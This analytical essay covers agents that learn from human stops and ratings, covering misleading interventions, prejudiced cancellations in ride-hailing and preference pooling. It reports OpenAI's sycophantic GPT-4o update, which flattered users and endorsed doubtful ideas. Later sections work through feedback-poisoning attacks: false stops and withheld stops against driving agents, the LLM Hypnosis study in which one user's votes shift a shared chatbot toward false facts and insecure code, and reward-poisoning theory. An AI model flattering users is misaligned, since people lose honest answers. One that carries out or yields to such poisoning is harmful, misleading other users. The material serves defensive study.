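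One interviewee switched off the driving system when running late because it was "great for obeying all the laws". The takeover showed what the driver wanted at that moment, but a system that treated it as a lasting preference would wrongly learn that people dislike law-abiding driving.

Drivers who often take over from an automated system are not necessarily dissatisfied with it. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes an MIT study of Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free driving system, in which drivers took control far more often than the researchers had expected. Pnina Gershon, the lead author, had assumed that drivers would switch the system on when it was available and off when they left the highway. She instead found what she called "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system". If she is right, many of the takeovers were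 closer to shared driving than to complaints about the system.

### Leaving because the job is done

People often leave a search engine or a chatbot because they have what they came for. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, studied searches in which the results page itself answers the question, so the person neither clicks on a result nor searches again, as when someone looks up tomorrow's weather and puts the phone away. They found that a significant share of abandoned searches could be of this kind, and that the share was higher on phones than on computers. They inferred this from the searches without asking the people who made them, so they could establish only that satisfaction was plausible.

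For satisfied users, the model's link between annoyance and stopping is reversed. Suppose 80% of users close a chatbot after a helpful answer and 30% after an unhelpful one, while the rest ask again. The logistic formula fits these figures only if the accumulated cost is 2.2 higher after the helpful answer. The system would therefore learn that help annoys people, even if no user made a mistake. The agent could then keep its users longer by leaving its answers incomplete.

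### Experience and trust

Tolerance is a constant in the TerMDP, but people become more or less willing to interrupt an agent as they get to know it. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, according to The Greek Courier's reprint, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a model with fixed tolerance, the increase can only come from the agent's work. Going from 5% to 9% in the logistic formula takes an additional cost of 0.63, so the model would imply that the agent annoys experienced users more than new ones.

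A change in how people supervise is a more likely explanation. When Anthropic published these figures, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action, so a new user who disliked a proposed edit could refuse it. Experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed, according to the summary of Anthropic's findings in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The same objection could therefore appear as a refusal from a new user and as an interruption from an experienced one. The two percentages are also consistent with experienced users setting harder tasks or spotting mistakes sooner, or with people whom the agent annoyed badly giving up before they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much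 more often", which is fair in percentage points, although the rate nearly doubled.

The absence of a stop can also mislead, because a user may approve an action out of habit, and a habitual click is much weaker evidence of approval than the TerMDP assumes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. Anthropic is defending its decision to replace manual review as the default on several plans, and it acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

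Nordhoff and De Winter cite earlier research on Autopilot users who became complacent and even slept while the system was on. Trust can therefore make drivers intervene less often, though it seems to have made users of a coding agent intervene more often. A developer who sees the rate of stops change can't tell from the rate alone whether the agent or the people changed.

### Why more data doesn't cure a shared mistake

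Tennenholtz and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks as data accumulates, so a developer might reasonably hope that enough stops will outweigh random mistakes. If a passenger presses stop by accident once in a thousand steps, regardless of what the car is doing, the accidental stops are equally likely during good and bad driving, and they hardly change the comparison between the two.

Mistakes that recur in the same situation don't cancel out. Suppose a passenger with a tolerance of 4 wrongly believes that the car can't brake in time after merging into a narrow gap. At each step after a merge, they have an 11.9% chance of pressing the button, instead of 1.8%. After 20 such steps, the data will typically favour a merging penalty of 2 over no penalty by about 13 to 1. After 100 steps, the odds are more than 400,000 to 1.

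The system is right in a sense, because this passenger does press the button after merges. But the passenger objects to crashing, and wouldn't press if they knew how good the brakes were. Nothing in the system's own statistics indicates a problem.

Pooling stop signals from more passengers helps only if the passengers make different mistakes. One person's fear of roundabouts has little effect on the pooled data when thousands of others don't share it. But if most passengers hold the same false belief because they saw the same crash video, no amount of pooling will correct it.

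### Modelling the mistakes as well

Most methods for inferring preferences treat bad choices as random noise around good ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argued in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that human errors are more systematic than this, because they come from lasting false beliefs, poor planning and temptation. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

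Their remedy is to estimate the errors together with the preferences. They described an imaginary person by what the person values, what they believe, how noisy their choices are and how strongly they favour the present. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1 / (1 + *kd*) of its value, where a larger *k* means a stronger preference for the present. Under this rule, a small treat nearby can outweigh a larger benefit later, even for somebody who had planned to resist it. They then used a program to find which combinations of these traits best explained the person's choices.

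In one test, an imaginary person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. Under a model that doesn't account for temptation, these choices imply a preference for doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, give or take 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. The judges' guesses were the only standard for checking the model, because an imaginary person has no true preference.

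In 2020, Gong and Zhang developed a method that estimates people's beliefs about how the world works along with their preferences. Shaheen and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a system that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of what people want. A stopping model could similarly estimate what each passenger believes about the brakes as well as how much they dislike merging.

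Several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues show this with a variation on their example in which a noodle shop on the route is closed. The person may have taken the longer walk to the café to avoid the doughnuts, or because they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. A button press contains less information than a walk. A passenger who dislikes narrow merges and one who thinks the brakes are weak may press at exactly the same moments, and then no number of presses will distinguish them. The system's inference will depend on what its designer assumed at the start.

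Telling the two apart requires a different kind of evidence. A developer could explain to passengers how well the car brakes and see whether they stop pressing, roughly as Shaheen and colleagues did with the elf's tiles. This works only if the developer has already guessed which false belief to look for.

Another option is to trust the details of an intervention less. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat an intervention on a robot arm as a comparison in which the person's action was better than the one the robot proposed. The robot also receives a reward of 1 whenever it completes the task, which it uses to estimate the value of each action. The higher the estimated value of the person's action relative to the robot's, the more weight the comparison gets.

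The researchers also tested OHP-RL with coarse guidance. Interventions normally moved the arm close to the right path, but in this test they only moved it away from unsafe areas. On a task that required moving a sandbag, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while the success rate of a method that relies more on imitating the person fell from 66% to 30%.

These interventions were imprecise in a consistent way, so the result suggests that a learner can withstand some systematic error. But the person was still right about which areas were unsafe, and the method also learned from the task reward. On an easier task, pressing a bell, success dropped from 100% to 34% when the researchers trained the policy on the comparisons without the reward-based part of its training. A system that learns about a passenger's comfort only from stops has no second source of information like the task reward.

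### The GPT-4o case

A well-documented case of sincere feedback misleading a widely used system involves ratings rather than stops. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

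A thumbs-down is a clearer signal than a closed window because it at least distinguishes displeasure from satisfaction. But even honest ratings favored agreement too much, because many people enjoy it. Since their ratings erred in the same direction, collecting more of them would not have helped.

OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release either. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. The trial was a poor safeguard against this error because its users were as likely to enjoy agreement as the people whose ratings had trained the model.

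## Prejudiced stops and unequal harm

Better information might have prevented many of the misleading stops described so far, but it wouldn't necessarily help when a passenger knows the car is driving well and presses the button because of the people who live on the street. The agent can correctly infer that this passenger doesn't want to be there and still learn to avoid streets where those people live, a rule no developer would write into a reward function.

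### How a fear becomes a cost

Suppose driverless taxis serve a city where riders stop 2% of trips in most districts and 10% of trips in one district they fear. The cars drive equally well everywhere. If we simplify by treating each trip as a single step, with one chance for the rider to press the button, the stopping formula becomes ρ(*c* − *b*).

A stop rate can be converted back to a cost using its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a stop divided by the chance of no stop. A rate of 2% gives ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9, and a rate of 10% gives ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.2. If ordinary districts have a cost of zero, the riders' tolerance is 3.9, and a cost of 1.7 accounts for the extra stops in the feared district. In the coin game, that would be almost like hitting two coins at the start of every trip.

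If a completed trip earns 1 and a stopped trip earns 0, the average reward is 0.98 in an ordinary district and 0.90 in the feared one, or about 8% less. Given two otherwise identical requests, an agent that maximizes reward always takes the one from outside the feared district, so its service there can fall by much more than 8%. It also drives around the district whenever the detour reduces the reward by less than 8%. The agent learns to avoid the district even though nine out of ten trips there ended without a stop.

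Most of the riders may have no prejudice. If a tenth of them stop 82% of their trips in the district and the rest stop 2%, the overall rate is again 10%. Deleting the district's name from the data wouldn't reliably help, because the cameras still show its streets, and a network that predicts stops can use anything that distinguishes them from other streets.

### Evidence that people end rides unequally

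The closest measured evidence comes from ride-hailing, where the driver ends the interaction. Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, sent passengers on nearly 1,000 rides along controlled routes in Boston. Each passenger had one account with an African American-sounding name and another with a white-sounding name, and was randomly assigned which to use. Uber drivers, who saw the name only after accepting a ride, were twice as likely to accept and then cancel when the name sounded African American. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it had no effect on their cancellations.

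The Lyft result doesn't show that its drivers were fairer, since a driver who sees the name first can decline the request. Hiding the name until later may move the prejudice from declined requests to cancellations. Chris Parker, who ran a similar experiment, argues in American University's *Insights and Impact* that withholding names and photos from the initial request solves the problem of slow matching for people of colour but makes cancellations matter more. A design meant to prevent discrimination can therefore concentrate it in the record of stops.

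Parker and Jorge Mejia ran their own experiment in Washington, D.C., in late 2018, varying riders' names and profile pictures. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Racial Bias in Rideshare Platforms* (2020), drivers cancelled on about 3% of white riders and 8% of riders from under-represented minorities. They also cancelled more often on riders whose picture had a rainbow filter, while the rider's gender made no detectable difference. At peak times, the racial gap narrowed but the gap for rainbow pictures did not.

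In log-odds, 3% and 8% differ by about 1.0. If a company trained its dispatch software on these cancellations with the one-step model, and the software could recognise minority riders by name, photo or pick-up point, it would penalise accepting one of them about as much as hitting a coin. These researchers showed that the signal is prejudiced, but none of them trained an agent on the cancellations to show that a system had learned the prejudice.

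How prejudiced a person's stop signal is also depends on what the screen shows them. In *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024) worked with Uber to change what drivers see. The trial's public registration (Knittel, *Using information to curb racial discrimination*, 2024) lists 3,600 drivers in each of three cities, Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle, split into groups of 1,200. One group in each city kept the standard app, another saw the passenger's rating in larger type and a different colour, and the third saw the passenger's name from the start.

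With the standard app, drivers cancelled more often the more common the passenger's name was among African Americans. Making the rating more prominent eliminated this bias, while showing the name earlier had little detectable effect. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to screens but did not randomly assign names to passengers, so the evidence for the effect of the larger rating is stronger than the evidence linking names to cancellations. The rating result suggests that some of the prejudice in a stop record can disappear when people see more relevant information.

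These cancellations also did less harm than the rates suggest. Ge and colleagues found that the cancellations didn't measurably lengthen waits for Uber. Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, explain why with a simulation of ride-hailing in Chicago. They estimate that only slightly more than 3% of drivers need to discriminate to produce the gaps found in the experiments. When one of these drivers cancels, the app quickly finds another, who probably doesn't discriminate, so the average extra wait is less than a minute. They estimate that the extra wait for traditional taxis is about ten times as long.

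The app protects riders in this simulation because it treats a cancellation as one driver's decision and tries the next driver. Software that learned from cancellations would instead carry the preferences of 3% of drivers into every later assignment.

### One cost function for unlike people

The five supervisors in Tennenholtz and colleagues' driving-game study contributed to a single model, and a taxi company would probably start by pooling its riders' stops in the same way. Pooling gives some riders more influence than others, even if each has one button. Suppose a patient rider stops 2% of ordinary trips, an impatient rider stops 20%, and both dislike some manoeuvre equally, by 1 unit. The manoeuvre raises the patient rider's rate to about 5% and the impatient rider's to about 40%. The impatient rider's dislike therefore has about six times as much effect on the pooled record.

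The ability to press the button also matters. In a hypothetical example, a taxi can wait an extra minute at the kerb before leaving. The wait mildly annoys 95% of riders, who stop 4% of trips with it and 2% of trips without it. The other 5% need the time because they use wheelchairs or travel with small children. They stop 2% of trips with the wait and 50% of trips without it.

| Situation of the 5% who need the wait | Overall stop rate with the wait | Overall stop rate without it | What the agent learns |
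|---|---|---|---|
| They can press the button whenever they want | 3.9% | 4.4% | Wait |
| They reach the button one time in five | 3.8% | 2.4% | Leave at once |
| They have given up on the service | 4.0% | 2.0% | Leave at once |

Each person's preferences are the same in all three rows. The agent learns the opposite lesson because some people can't reach a button, and that lesson gets stronger once those people stop using the taxis, since the company's log then contains only satisfied customers and people in a hurry.

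Research on chatbots has gone further into what pooling does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences people's feedback but isn't available to the learning system *hidden context*. It can be a person's income, their mood or which instructions they were following. The researchers prove that the standard way of fitting one score to many people's comparisons ranks options by a voting rule known as the Borda count:

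BC(*a*) = the average, over all options *b*, of the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *a* to *b*.

This rule depends mostly on how often people prefer an option, not on how much they prefer it. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to the poorest fifth of users and −1 to everyone else, who find it a slight nuisance, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But users prefer the answer without it in four-fifths of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

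Stops carry somewhat more information about intensity than comparisons do, because people who mind something more stop more often. This is how 5% of the taxi riders could prevail in the first row of the table. But a rider can stop each trip only once, whether they are irritated or terrified, so a stop record also understates extreme feelings.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled score as belonging to a "mythical" user and ask how badly real users can fare when a system serves this person. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the system actually delivers, in the worst case. A method that receives one comparison from each user can't guarantee a distortion below

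(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With β = 5, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, yet the limit is still 2.5, which means that users could get only 40% of the satisfaction that was possible. The usual method of training chatbots has a worst case at least about twice as bad when β is large, and far worse when the trained model must stay close to its starting behaviour.

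This result concerns average satisfaction, so it matters even to someone with no particular concern for minorities. But it describes a worst case, and an average can also hide an unhappy group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured satisfaction by group in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure satisfaction. The pooled method that Gölz and colleagues had proved optimal for the population left the worst-served group with an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more satisfaction. A policy that accounted for group membership reduced the distortion to 1.08.

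The method requires the groups to be specified in advance, and its error depends on the number of users from each group. The dataset must be ten times as large to give the same guarantee for a group that makes up 2% of users as for one that makes up 20%. The shortage of data would be worse for stops, because a small group that finds the service unpleasant also takes fewer trips.

Losses can accumulate for the same people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that disagreement among raters often reflects different reasonable views, so pooling their ratings determines which of those views a system can still detect. Much of the newer evidence comes from simulated raters. *Procedural Fairness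 Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for instance, uses 60 of them in three equal groups, designed to prefer concise, detailed or formal answers.

Developers can at least check for disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer and measured how much of the variation the visible text explained. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for harmlessness ratings alone. Mixing the two without labels lowered the figure to 53%, which correctly indicated that raters had followed different standards. The same check might reveal that riders disagree about a district, but it would not flag a fear of the district that nearly all of them shared.

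To handle the disagreement, the researchers chose answers by the low end of the estimated range, so an answer that scored very badly on one standard lost out. This cut the rate at which their scoring model scored harmful answers to trick prompts higher than safe ones from 25% to 13%. The method is sensible for a chatbot that someone is trying to trick into writing malware, but applied to the taxis, it would let every frightened group of riders veto where the cars go.

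### Stops as a voice for people whom designers overlooked

There is a good case that learning from stops is fairer than using a reward function written by engineers, which gives no weight to needs the engineers haven't thought of. Under such a reward function, wheelchair users would have to find the company's complaints form and persuade somebody to read it. In the first row of the table, their stops alone changed the behaviour of the whole fleet, against the wishes of 95% of riders, because those riders cared less. Tennenholtz and colleagues use stops because human preferences are too complex to write down in advance, and that reason applies most strongly to people unlike the designers.

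The argument holds when the people concerned use the service and can reach the button, but it also applies to prejudice. If wheelchair users make up a twentieth of riders, they can teach the cars to wait at the kerb. In the same way, a prejudiced tenth of riders can teach the cars to avoid a district. People would judge these requests very differently by considering who needs what and who bears the burden, but the log doesn't record that information. If developers discount all small groups with strong reactions, they will ignore the wheelchair users as well as the prejudiced riders.

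### Why the avoided district stays avoided

Fears can fade, and new riders may never have had them. The agent can find this out only if it still goes to the district. Suppose the estimated cost of 1.7 rests on 100 trips with ten stops, and that riders would now stop only 2% of trips there, as they do elsewhere. After another 100 trips, the record would show 12 stops in 200 trips, and the estimated cost would be 1.1. After another 900 trips instead of 100, it would be about 0.35. If the agent makes no more trips there, the estimate stays at 1.7.

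Data from the rest of the city can't fix this. In the error bound of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the error for a particular situation shrinks as the agent visits that situation more often, and the agent has stopped visiting the district it avoids. The researchers also remark that an agent seeking the most reward may not need to estimate the cost of every situation, and they leave the question for future work. This could well be true for the agent. If trips elsewhere pay as well, it loses nothing by being wrong about one district, so the usual measure of its performance doesn't reflect the mistake, even though it leaves people there unable to get a taxi.

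TermPG's optimism about uncertain costs helps when the evidence is thin. Suppose the agent has made ten trips to the district and one rider stopped it. Each of the three cost networks trains on a random resample of the runs, which leaves out any one run about 37% of the time, so there is a 75% chance that at least one network trains without the stop. That network will probably rate the district as harmless, and since the agent uses the lowest of the three estimates, it will go back.

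If the same stop rate comes from ten stops in 100 trips, the chance that any of the three resamples shows a rate as low as 2% is less than 1%. All three networks will therefore almost certainly give the district a low value, so optimism gives little protection against a prejudice that enough riders have acted on.

Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments don't settle how well this works in practice. In their version of Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, the average score was 8.2 with optimism and 1.3 without it. In another game, Asterix, optimism made no difference. The researchers never planted an unfounded dislike to check whether the agent would get over it.

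Optimism also adds a risk. Some districts have more stops for good reasons, perhaps because children run into the road there, and an optimistic agent will return to those districts too. Because its estimates are least certain where it has the least data, it will experiment most in places it seldom serves and on passengers it seldom carries, who also have the least influence on the pooled record.

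### Who bears the harm

People who live in a district that a self-driving taxi avoids can't use its stop button to object. Pedestrians and cyclists can't use it either. If passengers stop the taxi for driving slowly behind bicycles, the agent may learn to avoid giving cyclists room, and the cyclists can't correct it with a stop signal of their own.

In a simulation of Chicago by Cobb and colleagues, based on real data, Black riders would wait about 50% longer than white riders on average even if no driver discriminated, because of where they live. Cobb and colleagues value the time that Black riders would save with equal waits at $4.2 million to $7.0 million a year. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination* explains that Black residents live mostly in the south of the city, which is far from the busy centre and has fewer drivers nearby. This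 gap has nothing to do with learning from stops, but a fleet that learned to avoid the same neighbourhoods would presumably widen it. It would also weaken the protection that riders get from rapid rematching, which depends on another car being close by.

Refusals harm people in other ways too. *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination* describes a field experiment on a Hungarian carpooling platform in which drivers approved 70% of requests from control passengers, 56% from disabled passengers and 52% from Roma. According to the paper, people who are turned down can't tell whether it was because of who they are, and this uncertainty can itself cause anxiety. The experiment studied refusals before a ride, but the same would apply to stops, and with a learned policy the company might not know the reason either.

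Workers could suffer in two ways. An agent that assigned shifts and learned from resignations would mainly learn what matters to employees who can afford to resign. A company might also use stops to judge workers directly. Mejia suggests, according to INFORMS, that platforms could give fewer ride requests to drivers whose cancellations show bias. This is reasonable, but individual records are short. A driver who cancels on 3% of all riders, regardless of race, still has a 12% chance of cancelling on at least two of their first 20 minority riders, which looks like a rate of 10% or more.

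Experiments have shown that drivers cancel on some people more than others, and coffee drinkers' ratings show that a pooled system can serve some groups worse than it needs to. The examples of the abandoned district, the cyclists and the employees are inferred from how the learning methods work. None of these studies connects the findings to the inferences by training an agent on real people's prejudiced stops and then measuring whom it avoids.

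## People who stop or spare an agent to mislead it

A rider who presses a taxi's stop button because they fear the neighbourhood wants to leave the area. An attacker may be comfortable there but presses the same button to change what the cars will do next month, and cares about the trip only because the company will train on it.

A person who stops or spares an agent to mislead it has to know or guess that stops are used in training. That is not hard to guess when a company asks drivers to help improve its software each time they take over, as Tesla does.

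### Who would do it, and why

Some attackers stop a driverless taxi that is driving well. A resident tired of taxis on their street could book rides along it and stop every one. Staff of a rival firm could do the same on the busiest routes, and so could an opponent of driverless cars or a teenager who finds it funny. In each case the company's log shows a paying customer who ended a trip.

Others let the car keep driving badly when they should stop it. This takes more nerve, since they have to sit through the bad driving. A contractor who supervises test cars might do it because the company pays more for long stretches without an intervention. A saboteur who wants the cars to crash would also withhold stops. Both are hard to catch because the record of a withheld stop looks like the record of an uneventful drive.

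Someone without an account can frighten passengers into pressing the button by repeatedly stepping into the road in front of taxis. The passengers' stops are sincere, so a company that checked its riders' honesty would find nothing wrong. A filter that looks for a cause in the surrounding traffic, like the one in *DRARL*, would accept the stops because the person in the road is a real cause.

People can also act as a group. One person who stops 50 trips on the same street is easy to notice, but if 50 people each stop one trip there, each customer record looks ordinary.

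An attack is sometimes hard to distinguish from an honest opinion. The resident sincerely dislikes having taxis on the street, and the company might want to know that. But a system that learns from stops treats each one as a sign that the ride was uncomfortable, so it would mistake the resident's complaint about traffic for a rider's discomfort.

### What false stops and false silence do to the estimate

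Suppose taxis make 1,000 trips along a street where honest riders stop the taxi on 2% of trips. If attackers take 50 of those trips and always stop the taxi, the other 950 trips produce 19 honest stops, and the overall stop rate is 6.9%. If each trip again counts as one chance to press the button, the log-odds rise from −3.9 to −2.6, which gives the street a false penalty of about 1.3. That is more than the penalty for hitting a coin in the driving game. If a short ride costs $10, the attackers have spent $500.

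Suppose riders stop a dangerous manoeuvre 10% of the time, and then half of them decide never to stop it. The rate falls to 5%, and the estimated cost falls by about 0.75. Relative to ordinary driving, which riders stop 2% of the time, the manoeuvre's cost falls from 1.7 to 0.95, so the agent treats it as a little more than half as bad as it is.

The two attacks change almost the same number of verdicts, but the attack by silence needs ten times as many people. Of the 50 riders who always stop, one would have stopped anyway, which leaves 49 changed verdicts. Of the 500 observers who never stop the manoeuvre, 450 would have let it continue anyway, which leaves 50. The table shows how both effects grow with the share of attackers.

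| Share of attackers | Cost added by always stopping on the street | Cost removed by never stopping the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 3.93 | 0.75 |

A small minority can therefore do much more by pressing the button than by leaving it alone, unless the panel is small. With five supervisors, as in the driving-game study by Tennenholtz and colleagues, one dishonest member would provide about 20% of the verdicts. A company that relies on a single supervisor in each test car may have no other verdict on a particular drive.

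False stops also do more damage as a company improves its cars, because honest riders stop the cars less often and false stops make up a larger share of the total. If honest riders stopped 20% of trips on the street, the same 50 attackers would add a penalty of only 0.23.

The two methods work better together. Suppose honest riders stop the dangerous manoeuvre 10% of the time and a safe alternative 2% of the time. If 8% of riders always stop the safe alternative and never stop the dangerous manoeuvre, the overall stop rates become 9.8% for the safe alternative and 9.2% for the dangerous manoeuvre. An agent trained on this record would slightly prefer the dangerous manoeuvre, even though 92% of riders responded honestly.

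Attackers must be selective to have these effects, because stops spread evenly over every street would only raise the background rate. They must also be selective about when they withhold stops. If half of all riders never pressed the button, the stop rates would fall from 2% to 1% for ordinary driving and from 10% to 5% for the manoeuvre, but the gap between their costs would hardly change. A passenger who sleeps through every trip therefore distorts this comparison less than one who withholds stops only during the manoeuvre.

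Honest riders can eventually outweigh a one-off attack, but even if the 50 attackers never return, the false cost falls to 0.1 only after about 24,000 trips on that street. The agent may make few trips on a street it has learned to avoid. The damage from withheld stops can be easier to undo, because the car keeps performing the manoeuvre, giving honest observers more chances to stop it. But people have to go through the dangerous manoeuvre to provide that correction.

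TermPG's optimism does little to counter 69 stops in 1,000 trips, for the same reason that it couldn't undo a widely shared prejudice. For the dangerous manoeuvre, the optimism helps the attackers, because the agent uses the network that gives the lowest estimate of the cost.

### The missing experiment

These results are all calculated from the stopping model. No published preprint appears to report a test of a deliberate attack on an agent that learns from stops, so it is unknown how closely a real system would match them.

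The closest experiments with interventions used supervisors who were unhelpful but not hostile. Luo and colleagues replaced all the useful interventions with random ones, which made their robot hand much worse at turning a pen, but an attacker would usually be one supervisor among many. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared learning methods using three kinds of simulated supervisor: one took over at random, one after bad actions and one when progress stalled. Each steered with a policy meant to complete the task, which succeeded in about 50–70% of attempts, to match the imperfect help that real people gave.

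The ranking of the methods depended on which supervisor the researchers used. HIL improved when interventions came at random and did worse when they followed bad actions, while HG-DAgger, which imitates people's corrections, benefited from interventions after bad actions. Only the supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as tests with real people. A method that does well with one kind of supervisor may therefore do badly with another. A hostile supervisor differs more from a cooperative one than these three supervisors differ from each other.

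Some studies test hostile teachers who compare examples of the agent's behavior instead of stopping it. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), four simulated experts judged a simulated robot's attempts at tasks such as opening a door, and one of them consistently gave hostile answers. The success rate of PEBBLE, a standard method, dropped sharply. A method that also learned how much to trust each expert kept a high success rate because it gave the hostile expert a negative weight, which reversed that expert's answers.

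Yamagata and McConville (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had already reported that a learner could estimate each trainer's reliability when some were adversarial. Such estimates suit a small team whose members each give plenty of feedback, but a taxi company may carry a given rider only a few times. The hostile expert in the door test was also unreliable throughout, whereas a resident might give honest verdicts everywhere except on their own street.

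### One user's votes and a shared language model

Better evidence about ordinary users comes from language models that learn from votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one user could change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone else. Their attacker could only write prompts and vote on the replies.

The attacker writes prompts that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely, and votes for the false reply whenever it appears. The false reply has to appear sometimes so that the attacker can vote for it, but not every time, because training would then have little left to strengthen. When the company trains the model on its users' votes, the false reply becomes more likely, including in conversations with people who have never seen the attacker's prompts.

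The researchers built the record of votes themselves and used it to train small open models. Their main results are for one called Zephyr-7B. In the basic set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Most of the training used KTO, a method that learns from separate up and down votes.

In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Before training, the model chose the false statement over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that other users would ask. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only such scores would not have noticed the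 change.

The number of false votes mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of cases. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary votes don't cancel hostile ones because the ordinary votes are about other subjects. Similarly, in the taxi example, honest trips on other streets don't reduce the false penalty on the resident's street.

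The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 200 hostile examples led the model to write code with the security flaw in 60% of its free-form answers.

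The researchers' explanation is that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, a driving agent could be an easy target, because it can already take another street, and the attacker only has to make it do so more often.

The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported effect was 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in free answers. This is far smaller than the KTO result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

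The study is good evidence that ordinary votes can change what a model says, but weaker evidence that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot. The attacker supplied between 1% and 50% of all the feedback, which would be a huge amount on a popular service. The researchers tested their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false reply 43% of the time, but they did not train it. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

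Votes also give an attacker more control than stops do. A user can vote for a particular false sentence, but a rider who stops a car can only discourage what it has just done. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that interventions alone don't fully specify a task, so its method combines avoiding interventions with the policy the agent started from. An attacker who uses stops to keep taxis off one street would have little control over which street they use instead, unless there are only two possible routes, in which case discouraging one has the same effect as recommending the other.

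A chatbot user can also create the situation they want to vote on, whereas a rider chooses where to go but can't make the car merge into a narrow gap. A false stop takes a whole ride, while a vote takes seconds. The TerMDP also divides the blame for a stop among everything the car did beforehand, so part of the blame for a false stop may fall on actions the attacker wasn't targeting.

### When false rewards work, and when they don't

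Researchers have studied mathematically when an attacker can succeed, but they usually assume an attacker much more powerful than any taxi rider. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who watches every action and can replace the agent's reward with a false one. They measure the size of the attack by adding up all these changes.

They call a task attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow a chosen policy in almost every run while the interference needed per run shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the attacker only has to interfere when the agent departs from the chosen policy, which happens less often as the agent learns. Similarly, once the taxis avoid the street, the resident has no more rides to stop.

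Their result covers linear Markov decision processes, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and action, and the odds of what happens next also depend linearly on those features. The test is to look for false reward weights that meet three conditions:

- in every situation the chosen policy reaches, its action is worth at least ε more than any other action;
- the rewards for the chosen policy's own actions stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing when the agent obeys;
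- the weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The task is attackable if these conditions can hold with ε greater than zero, which a standard optimisation program can check. If the conditions can't hold that way, the total tampering needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of runs, even against an ordinary learning method with no defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a task intrinsically robust.

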